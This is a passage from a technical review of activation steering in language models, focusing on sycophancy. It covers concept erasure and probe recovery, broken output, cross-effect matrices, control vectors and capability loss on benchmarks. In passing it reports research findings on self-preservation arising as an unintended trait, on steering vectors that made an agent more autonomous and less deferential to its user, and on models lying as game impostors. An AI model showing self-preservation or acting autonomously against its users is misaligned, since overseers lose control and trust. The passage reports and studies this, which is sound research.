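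Two studies from July 2026 also found that the task matters. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took style vectors built on one task and applied them to summaries and emails. Some styles barely transferred, while a tweet-like style became stronger. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 12B the effect depended mainly on the setting where the vector was applied, not the one it came from. Some vectors had no effect in their original setting but worked in another. A study that tests only the original setting can therefore overestimate or underestimate a vector's effect in other settings.

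### Erased but still recoverable

Harm can also remain as information inside the model that does not appear in its current replies. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers they train to detect a concept from the activations. Concept erasure is meant to make such probes fail.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (short for LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) with a mathematical guarantee. It makes the average activation the same for every class, for instance for sycophantic and frank examples:

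$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{sycophantic}] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{frank}].$$

A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, the probe therefore gives them the same average score. For convex losses, which include the usual training loss for classifiers, varying the scores around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, the groups' average activations must be equal. Among all linear edits (plus a constant shift) that make these averages equal, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

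Adding a steering vector moves both groups' activations by the same amount, so the gap between their averages stays the same and a linear probe can detect the trait as easily as before. Directional ablation along the mean difference closes that gap at the edited layer, but it generally changes the activations more than LEACE does.

But two groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose half the sycophantic examples lie at −1 along some direction, half lie at +1, and all the frank ones lie at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, yet a probe that measures the distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative about how examples rank. If nine out of ten sycophantic examples lie at 1, the other lies at −9, and all the frank ones lie at 0, the averages are again equal, but a sycophantic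 example scores higher than a frank one 90% of the time.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) later made nonlinear recovery harder, and found that concepts became steadily harder to recover as its method discarded more dimensions of the representation.

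*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erased data with three kinds of nonlinear probe. On short biographies, the probes predicted the person's gender with 54% to 57% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender. On a second dataset, a neural network was 3 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class, while a probe that compared each example with its nearest neighbors was 7 points more accurate than that baseline. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of erasure if researchers tried only one kind.

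Linear erasure is sometimes enough. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about syntax and concluded that translation and semantic parsing relied mostly on linearly encoded syntax. None of these studies reports a comparable result for sycophancy.

A model may need to represent flattery in order to recognise it, so recoverable information is not itself harm. Biased behaviour can also survive successful linear erasure. *LEACE* reports an experiment on biographies in which erasure left linear probes unable to detect gender better than chance. A classifier that predicted people's professions had been more accurate for one gender than the other, and erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased data raised the gap to 0.158. The gap may persist because LEACE equalises the average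 representations of men and women over the whole dataset, but these can still differ within a single profession.

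## Side effects that steering adds

Steering can also introduce new faults. In the crudest cases, the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. In others, it stays fluent but its character changes. For example, the model may become argumentative or stop asking questions when a request is unclear. Both kinds of fault count as added side effects under the two-question test, and they correspond to artifacts in audio.

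Buchan's sycophancy vector caused both side effects, at different strengths. At a coefficient of 2, more than 88% of replies were valid and they were no shorter than before, but agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, had dropped by 20%. The text collapsed only at a coefficient of 4. A check for broken text would therefore have passed a coefficient of 2, even though the model was already contradicting people who were right. The model had probably not lost the facts, because its activations before a sycophantic "yes" differed clearly from those before a justified one. However, the steering vector overlapped equally with both sets of activations.

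### Broken output

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls output degenerate if it contains recognisable words but conveys no coherent meaning. Typical signs are repeated words, runs of punctuation, and formatting that continues without content. The paper warns that automated safety classifiers may count such output as successful steering. The same can happen with sycophancy, since a reply that only repeats one word contains no flattery. Unless researchers count degenerate replies separately, an added side effect will look like a reduction in leftover harm.

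*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports both success and breakage rates for six vectors built from different selections of training examples. At a coefficient of 8, all six had success rates of 97% to 100%. Four broke at most 1% of responses, but the other two broke 25% and 37%. The vector that broke 25% had already reached 97% success at a coefficient of 6, where it broke only 2%.

Simple rules often miss broken text that people can spot easily. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) flags a completion if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. All three rules miss text with a separator, such as a comma, between the repeated words.

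The study therefore also measures how improbable the steered text is for the unsteered model, using the average negative log-probability per token. This average was 1.41 in one strongly steered setting and 0.32 without steering, and the difference revealed placeholder text that the rules had missed. But a loop is easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so repetitive text can score better than normal text. It makes sense to use both checks, since each finds problems that the other misses.

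Another option is a language-model judge. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used one to decide whether each of about 144,000 passages was degenerate and then to sort the degenerate ones by type. In a sweep over layers and strengths, the study kept only settings with an average coherence above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A setting can pass this limit even if most of its passages get the lowest score. For example, if 60% of the passages score 1 and the rest score 5, the average is 2.6.

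### The cross-effect matrix

Changes in character are harder to find, because researchers have to know what to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues looked for 67 behaviours at once in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include empathy, humour, caution with numbers and strictness in refusing. For each one, they built a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept it only if it moved that behaviour in the intended direction. That left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

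They tested every vector on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets. The sets include vague requests ("Book me a flight"), coding tasks, messages from angry customers and borderline safety questions. The prompts need to vary because some side effects appear only on certain kinds of prompts. If steering destroyed a model's empathy, for example, a test made up of coding tasks would never reveal it.

For each vector, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of coefficients in which no sampled reply broke. They used two limits: the text's perplexity for the unsteered model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability) could rise by at most 20%, and the share of unique content had to be at least 0.3. They then generated four replies per prompt at each of five evenly spaced coefficients in that range, and a judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.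 With $s_{jp}(\alpha)$ for the average score of behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ at coefficient $\alpha$, the effect of steering behaviour $i$ is the average slope

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\frac{\sum_\alpha (\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}(\alpha)}{\sum_\alpha(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}.$$

The cross-effect, in points on the judge's scale, is the slope times the width of the coefficient range. Suppose the coefficients are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for initiative are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 0.1 and the range is 4 wide, so the cross-effect is 0.4 points.

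The results form the cross-effect matrix, with one row per steered behaviour and one column per measured behaviour. Some entries will differ from zero by chance. Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 pairs to test, so even if no effect were real, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 170 of them. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the flagged pairs.

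### How common and how large

After this correction, steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. The average vector had 22 to 33 side effects, depending on the model. Within Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, measured from one end of the coefficient range to the other. Steering in one direction from the unsteered model covers only half that range, so a typical side effect is nearer 0.1 points, which few users would notice. But the largest effects are easy to notice. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative by 1.09 points across the full range.

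Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the effects depend on the particular vectors, but the control covers only six entries and one random seed, so it is weak evidence for matrices with thousands of entries.

The measurements are repeatable. When Ong and colleagues built each matrix twice, from separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (0.93). The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, reaching the study's target of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

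Removing the dominant pattern described earlier, from elaborate to terse, left roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged. In the Gemma models, these included much of the effect on safety-related behaviours, so a study that controlled only for elaboration would miss important side effects.

### Forecasting a side effect

A full matrix takes about 128,000 steered replies per model, so a way to predict cross-effects with fewer replies would be useful. Researchers often compare steering vectors by their cosine, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. In these three models, the plain cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same in either order, so it can't predict the pairs described earlier whose two effects have opposite signs (18% to 26% of pairs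 with significant effects both ways). A stricter test of both effects together confirmed all 39 of these pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. A low cosine with the model's refusal direction also did not show that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. From fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model, they train a linear probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ at a later layer, and a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steering layer. The forecast is

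$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j,$$

the steering vector carried forward through the model and then read by the probe. Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%.

The comparison with the plain cosine is closer. The cosine got 66% to 75% of signs right on the top tenth of its own predictions, and the difference from the new forecast is within the noise. The new forecast leads more clearly in ranking the whole list of side effects, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 for a new steering vector, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. It also covers behaviours for which no working vector exists.

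Neither method is good at finding the largest effects. Listing the behaviours that usually move most, whatever one steers, works better. Of the top five behaviours on such a list, 42% to 54% were among the most affected tenth, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. But making the list requires measuring a matrix first.

If the effect of one trait on another is known, the simplest guess is that the reverse effect has the same sign. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) uses this rule for traits that researchers train into a model. In the steering matrices, the rule would be right for 74% to 82% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. The training study also found that eliciting a harmless trait can raise a worrying one, most often self-preservation, so unintended changes of character also occur without editing activations.

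### What the matrix leaves out

Ong and colleagues choose coefficients at which the text stays coherent, so their matrices exclude the crudest artifacts, although three vectors in Gemma-3-4B got past their limits. This is sensible for studying character, since a judge's score for the empathy of gibberish means little. But the matrices don't cover higher strengths, which a developer may end up using to remove the last of the sycophancy.

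A slope also misses any effect that moves the score the same way in both steering directions. If the average scores in the earlier example were 2.4, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, steering would change initiative, but the slope would be zero. Damage from disturbing the model in any direction is the kind of side effect most likely to follow this pattern. The study found little curvature, but it checked only pairs that already had a significant slope.

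Whether a cross-effect counts as an error, and so as an added side effect, depends on the user's needs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards analogies made its explanations 0.89 points simpler for novices, which a beginner would welcome but a specialist might not. The matrix gives only the size and sign of the change.

Side effects can be clearer in models that act on their own. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an agent that could search the web, run code or ask the user. All five vectors mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference, including the one meant for deference. The persistence vector shifted autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence itself by only 0.52. Before steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector, 5% were questions and 48% ran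 code. A developer who steered only for persistence would probably not expect this kind of shift, and might not notice it by checking the fluency of the replies.

### Controls that disturb the model equally

Researchers can attribute a side effect to a particular vector only if they know what an equally strong push in another direction would do. Many studies use random vectors of the same length, but these usually disturb the output less than the steering vector does. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured the KL divergence that its steering vector caused at five strengths and compared it with the divergence caused by random vectors of the same length.

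| Coefficient | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random vectors | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

The random vectors caused only 54% to 60% of the divergence. If they also had fewer side effects, that could simply be because they were a weaker dose. (The steering vector's divergence quadruples each time the coefficient doubles, as the formula with the Fisher information predicts.)

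*SteerCheck* avoids this problem by matching KL divergence, but random directions had an effect there too. Luo and colleagues found that these directions moved the sycophancy score, on average, 26.5% as far as the real steering vector did, and with the same sign. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so this average shift must come from disturbing the model rather than pushing it one way. Fitting a slope over positive and negative coefficients would cancel the shift out.

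The results don't justify subtracting the 26.5% and treating the rest as specific to sycophancy. The real vector shifted the score by 4.23 and its exact opposite shifted it by −3.90, which average to 0.17. If both shifts included the random directions' average shift of 1.12, their average would be near 1.12.

The study also shows that a direction needs only a rough match to the steering vector to have most of its effect. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. The weak results for cosines in the cross-effect matrices don't necessarily contradict this, because the matrices compare vectors for different behaviours, which can affect each other in ways that their angle doesn't capture. *SteerCheck* measured all its directions on one behaviour, in one layer of one model, and many of them came from the same training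 examples.

One popular control can retain much of the concept it is meant to remove. Researchers randomly swap the "sycophantic" and "frank" labels within each pair of examples and rebuild the vector. A quarter of the 320 vectors made this way had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four had a larger effect than the original, all with cosines above 0.8. Researchers who use such a control could mistake a side effect of the sycophancy direction for a general effect of steering. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the comparison.

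Luo and colleagues used a different check for the contrariness that Buchan found. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy study would normally report. In three of the four, it lowered the score when the user was right, as one would expect if the model had learned to oppose the user.

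In free-text replies rated by three people, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points. The contrariness in DeepSeek's answer scores did not appear in its written replies, at least for these 64 facts, so scores for prepared answers can exaggerate a side effect as well as a benefit.

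### Distortion at equal effect

Comparing vectors at equal disturbance is a fair way to test whether one is specific. For choosing between steering methods, holding the intended effect equal and comparing the other effects is more useful, just as audio researchers should compare artifacts only between systems that remove the same amount of interference. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for three simple concepts, such as changing "run" to "runs". It increases each method's strength until the new verb form has a set share, such as 70%, of the two forms' combined probability. It then removes all the listed verb forms from the next-token distribution, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and measures off-target distortion as the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered versions.

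Their own method looks for the push $\delta$ that changes the concept by a set amount $\rho$ while moving the output as little as possible. If $q$ is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest and $F$ the Fisher information, the problem and its solution are

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\quad\text{with } q\cdot\delta=\rho, \qquad \delta^* = \rho\,\frac{F^{-1}q}{q^\top F^{-1}q}.$$

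In practice $F$ has no exact inverse, so the method uses an approximate one. In an example with two coordinates, $q=(1,1)$ and $\rho=1$, the output is four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, so $F$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. A straight push along $q$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and changes the output by 0.625, measured as $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ for a push $\delta$. The best push is $(0.2, 0.8)$, which has the same effect on the concept but changes the output by only 0.4, because it is mostly along the coordinate to which the output is less sensitive.

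On GPT-2 Small, the median off-target distortion of five existing methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times that of FishBack. On the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times that of FishBack. Individual cases vary widely around these medians. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack did better than the mean-difference vector in 69% of cases. In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, its advantage over a straight push was not significant. COAST, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, also minimises the collateral damage described earlier, while keeping the activation's length fixed.

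The rescaling in this measure has the same weakness as two-option scores. Suppose steering raises the total probability of the listed verb forms from 10% to 90% but leaves the proportions among all other words unchanged. The off-target distortion is zero, even though the model is now nine times as likely to write one of those verbs. It is also unclear whether a method that handles verb endings cleanly would handle sycophancy as cleanly, since nobody can list the words that belong to that concept.

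### Activations outside the natural range

In audio, an artifact is the part of the output that no permitted combination of the true sources can produce. The closest equivalent inside a steered model might be an activation that no ordinary text can produce, but by that definition practically all steering creates artifacts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt. Prompts consist of whole tokens, so there are only countably many, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A steering vector moves an activation off its point and has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even a push too small to change a single word does this, so it is more useful to measure how far outside the natural range an activation lies and what later layers do with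 it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless from harmful departures. A departure is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. To show the harmful kind, they built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and added the mean difference between the classes to the B inputs. The network then classified these inputs as A, but for one of them it did so only through a unit that is inactive for every natural input. In an extended version of the network, the same unit combined with a context signal to produce a third output, C, which the signal was too weak to produce alone. A steered model could likewise pass every test and still misbehave in an untested context. However, this is a constructed example, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling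 which departures are harmful.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that unnatural activations cause broken text in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a billion ordinary activations. After steering, they added noise to the activation and used the diffusion model to remove it, which pulled the activation back towards the natural range. One model steered to write about scientific testing got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for", but with the correction it wrote a normal sentence about testing methods. In three kinds of task, the correction made text more fluent at the same strength of the steered concept. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

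The correction is a little like removing artifacts from a recording while leaving the separation intact. However, applying it to unsteered activations made the language model slightly worse at predicting text. The correction also may not remove fluent side effects, because a natural activation can still be the wrong one.

Keeping activations within their natural range from the start may also help. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a surface fitted to the natural activations moved the answers smoothly from one day to the next, whereas straight-line steering produced unnatural mixtures of answers. *Why Steering Works* (2026) includes a formula in which the output becomes less valid as the activation leaves its natural range, but the paper assumes this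 link rather than demonstrating it.

Distance from the natural range is therefore more useful as a warning of broken text than as a definition of added side effects. Steering far beyond that range can still produce the intended answers, as it did for Shih and colleagues. A prompt can also cause side effects without any edit to the activations.

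## Capability that steering costs

A steered model may be franker with its users and still write fluently, yet solve fewer problems. Capability is easier to test than sycophancy because researchers can compare scores on an existing benchmark with and without steering. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Accuracy, perplexity and win rate

The most common test is MMLU, which has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, such as law and astronomy. A model that only guesses scores about 25%, and these correct guesses make losses look smaller than they are. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a fall in its score from 82% to 66% means that the share of questions it knows the answer to has dropped from 76% to 55%.

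MMLU accuracy can also stay level while other behaviour changes a lot. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. They added a vector while fine-tuning a model on data that teaches the trait, so that training would shift the weights less towards it, and removed the vector afterwards. Earlier work had recommended the technique because it preserves MMLU accuracy. In three models and at strengths from 0 to 3, MMLU accuracy moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and coherence didn't fall. But the models' refusal behaviour changed, in some cases substantially.

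Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models at run time, as in ordinary steering. Coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six combinations of model and trait, but fell to 40% when they steered Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination at full strength.

Perplexity can measure capability as well as reveal broken output. To measure capability, researchers have the steered model score ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, instead of having the unsteered model score steered text. This tests every word, but it is hard to tell from the average where the damage is. A 6.6% rise in perplexity could mean that every word became about 6% less probable, or that one word in a hundred became 600 times less probable. The steered model also predicts each word from the human author's text, so its mistakes don't build on each other as they would in its own reply.

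A third measure is the win rate. In AlpacaEval, a judge model picks the better of two replies to the same instruction, one steered and one unsteered. A win rate of 50% means no loss of capability. The win rate covers open-ended writing, but it doesn't show how much worse the replies are. It can approach zero if steering makes every reply slightly worse, but is about 25% if steering ruins half the replies and leaves the others unchanged. The judge may also prefer the trait that steering removed, in which case a franker reply would lose even if it were just as competent.

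Win rates can reveal damage that coherence scores miss. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B against toxicity by adding the same vector to every token. At a coefficient of 3, coherence was 90.5 out of 100, but the win rate on ordinary instructions was only 6%. The two tests used different prompts and slightly different layers, which may explain part of the contrast.

Steered replies can also be fluent without addressing the instruction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a judge rated replies from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance to the instruction. With a method that steers all layers of Gemma-2-2B, fluency fell by 0.07 and relevance by 0.48.

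### A budget for lost capability

Raj measured how strongly one can steer a model before its capability falls by more than a set amount. He built mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, self-preservation, preference for short-term rewards and cooperation with other AI systems. He steered each model in both directions on each behaviour, giving 56 combinations.

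For each behaviour, he used one part of the data to build the vector, another to choose the settings, and a third for the final test. He chose the layer based only on its effect on the behaviour. At that layer, he tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured accuracy on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event).

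A small measured loss could be due to chance, and so could the absence of one. For each benchmark $k$, Raj therefore computed a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy by resampling the questions 10,000 times. He took the lower end of the interval, $L_k(\alpha)$, and then the worst of the three benchmarks:

$$C(\alpha) = \min_k L_k(\alpha).$$

A coefficient was acceptable if $C(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$, where the loss budget $\varepsilon$ was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, if the three lower ends were −0.9, −1.6 and −2.1 points, the coefficient would fit the 3-point budget but not the 1-point budget. For each budget, Raj picked the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no nonzero coefficient was acceptable. He calls the largest effect within each budget the behaviour–capability frontier.

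He then froze the layer and coefficient and tested them on new questions. He kept a setting if the lower end of the interval for its behavioural effect was above zero and all three benchmarks were again within the budget. He did not retune settings that failed.

| Loss budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
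| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural effects carried over well from the validation data to the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.945 and almost the same average effect (0.125 and 0.124). These are two-option scores, with the weakness described earlier. Most failures at the smallest budget came from capability loss. Of the 24 settings, 23 kept their behavioural effect, but only nine kept capability loss within 1 point on the new questions.

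Raj notes that the low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious bounds rather than real damage, so it doesn't show that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point. Each check used 1,500 MMLU questions. If steering turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is unchanged, but the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{60}/1500$, or 0.5 points. The interval then reaches down to about −1.0, and the setting just fails the 1-point budget. With no net loss, a setting would fail the 3-point budget only if steering changed whether more than 500 answers were right.

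The benchmark that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models, so protecting only one benchmark would have allowed settings that damaged another.

### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj ran the frozen settings for the 3-point budget on two tests not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.63%.

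The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions. The average loss is six or seven questions, and the interval excluded zero for only 14 of the 56 settings. Still, stronger steering tended to cause larger losses. The rank correlation between the size of the push (relative to the usual size of the activations) and the loss was 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for the text prediction test.

One likely reason for the larger loss on GSM8K is that it requires a written solution, while the protected tests only require a choice between given answers. Steering acts on every token of the solution, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If steering added a 2% chance of error at each of eight steps, about 15% of otherwise correct solutions would fail. Answer format is a less likely cause because Raj scored the final numbers leniently.

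*VERS* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that reason at length before answering. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the accuracy loss grew with difficulty. On hard competition problems, every method tested lowered estimated accuracy at every model size from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. No setting met the study's requirement that the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy be no worse than −2 points. Weaker steering didn't clearly help. In the smallest model, halving the strength reduced the loss only from 7.0 to 5.6 points. Testing only easy questions may therefore miss most of the damage to a model that people use for hard ones.

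Steering can also improve one capability while damaging another. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of individual neurons to give four models a high or low level of each of five personality traits. All ten settings raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion caused the largest drop, 39.5 points. Because high and low levels of a trait had the same kind of effect, much of it probably comes from something the edits share rather than from the personality. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, so results from small models may overstate the damage to larger ones.

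Yang and colleagues also saw some scores outside the target improve under weak steering, but these gains disappeared or reversed when they steered in the opposite direction. By the two-question test, such gains are extra benefits, and a study should list them separately so that they don't cancel out losses.

Averages over models have the same problem. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) steered four models towards different reasoning styles, paragraph by paragraph, and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Three gained between 0.8 and 4.4 points, while Phi-4-reasoning fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. The average change, a loss of 1.8 points, doesn't describe any of the four models.

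### Steering only where it seems necessary

One way to protect capability is to leave activations alone when they need no correction. Herbster and colleagues compared two methods that attempt this with one that steers every token equally. They tested honesty using the scenarios described earlier, and compassion in models instructed to be dismissive towards distressed users.

All three methods use the same steering direction $\hat v$, which comes from a logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to tell activations from good and bad replies apart. The classifier also provides a boundary $m$ between the two groups. For each token, the methods measure $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, the position of the activation along the direction, and then add some multiple of $\hat v$:

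$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed}:\quad & \alpha(\mu_+-\mu_-) \quad\text{for every token}\\
\text{target}:\quad & \mu_+ + \alpha\sigma_+ - \rho \quad\text{if } \rho<m,\ \text{otherwise } 0\\
\text{mirror}:\quad & 2\alpha(m-\rho) \quad\text{if } \rho<m,\ \text{otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the good and bad examples, and $\sigma_+$ is the standard deviation of the good ones. The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same point. The mirror method reflects a token across the boundary when $\alpha$ is 1, and pushes it further when $\alpha$ is larger. (The paper's names for the three are Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient, Steer-to-Target-Projection and Steer-to-Mirror-Projection.)

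With invented positions, say $\mu_+=1$, $\mu_-=-1$, $m=0$ and $\sigma_+=0.1$, and the coefficients that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty on Llama, the methods would move three tokens by these amounts:

| Position before steering | Fixed, $\alpha=4$ | Target, $\alpha=36$ | Mirror, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (clearly dishonest) | 8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| −0.1 (just below the boundary) | 8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
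| 0.5 (on the honest side) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The methods differ most for the token just below the boundary, which the target method pushes almost as hard as a clearly dishonest one. This matters for the results on Llama-3.3-70B, where the trait scores run from 0 to 100 and MMLU is in percent:

| | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
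| Unsteered | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With the target method, honesty steering lowered the MMLU score by 16 points and compassion steering lowered it by only 4. Herbster and colleagues explain that on Llama, the activations for neutral text, including MMLU questions, lie around or below the honesty boundary. The target method therefore treats an ordinary exam question as dishonest and moves its token activations a long way. The mirror method also moves these activations, but only slightly, because they are close to the boundary.

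Results from a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, fit this explanation. The target method lowered its MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering. But the two models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to lower the boundary on Llama until neutral text lies above it and check whether MMLU recovers while honesty stays high.

The mirror method also removed less of the dishonesty, so the two methods aren't being compared at equal effect. It raised honesty by 38 points and lowered MMLU by 3, while the target method raised honesty by 53 and lowered MMLU by 16. The mirror method lost less MMLU per point of honesty gained, but the table can't show whether its loss would stay small at an honesty score of 77.

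A loss of capability can also look like a reduction in harm. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors towards honesty with the target method raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95%. They attribute the increase to honesty because they say the method causes no measurable capability loss. But their MMLU result for the same model and trait does show a loss, so the impostors may have lost some games because they played worse. With the mirror method, which lowers MMLU scores only slightly, the crew still won 80% of games, so honesty probably accounts for much of the change.

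Capability tests are harder to interpret when steering strength varies by prompt. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that predicts a steering coefficient for each prompt, and on MMLU these coefficients were close to zero. The MMLU score therefore shows that the method has little effect on exam questions, but not whether its steering is harmless when active. Testing that requires difficult questions that also trigger the steering. For sycophancy, these could be physics problems in which the user insists on a wrong answer.

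### Lost or not expressed

A lost capability is something the model can't do while it is being steered, since the effects of steering end when it stops. But a lower score may have another cause, such as an answer in the wrong format. A developer might fix the format with a better prompt, but would have to steer less or differently to recover an ability that steering suppresses.

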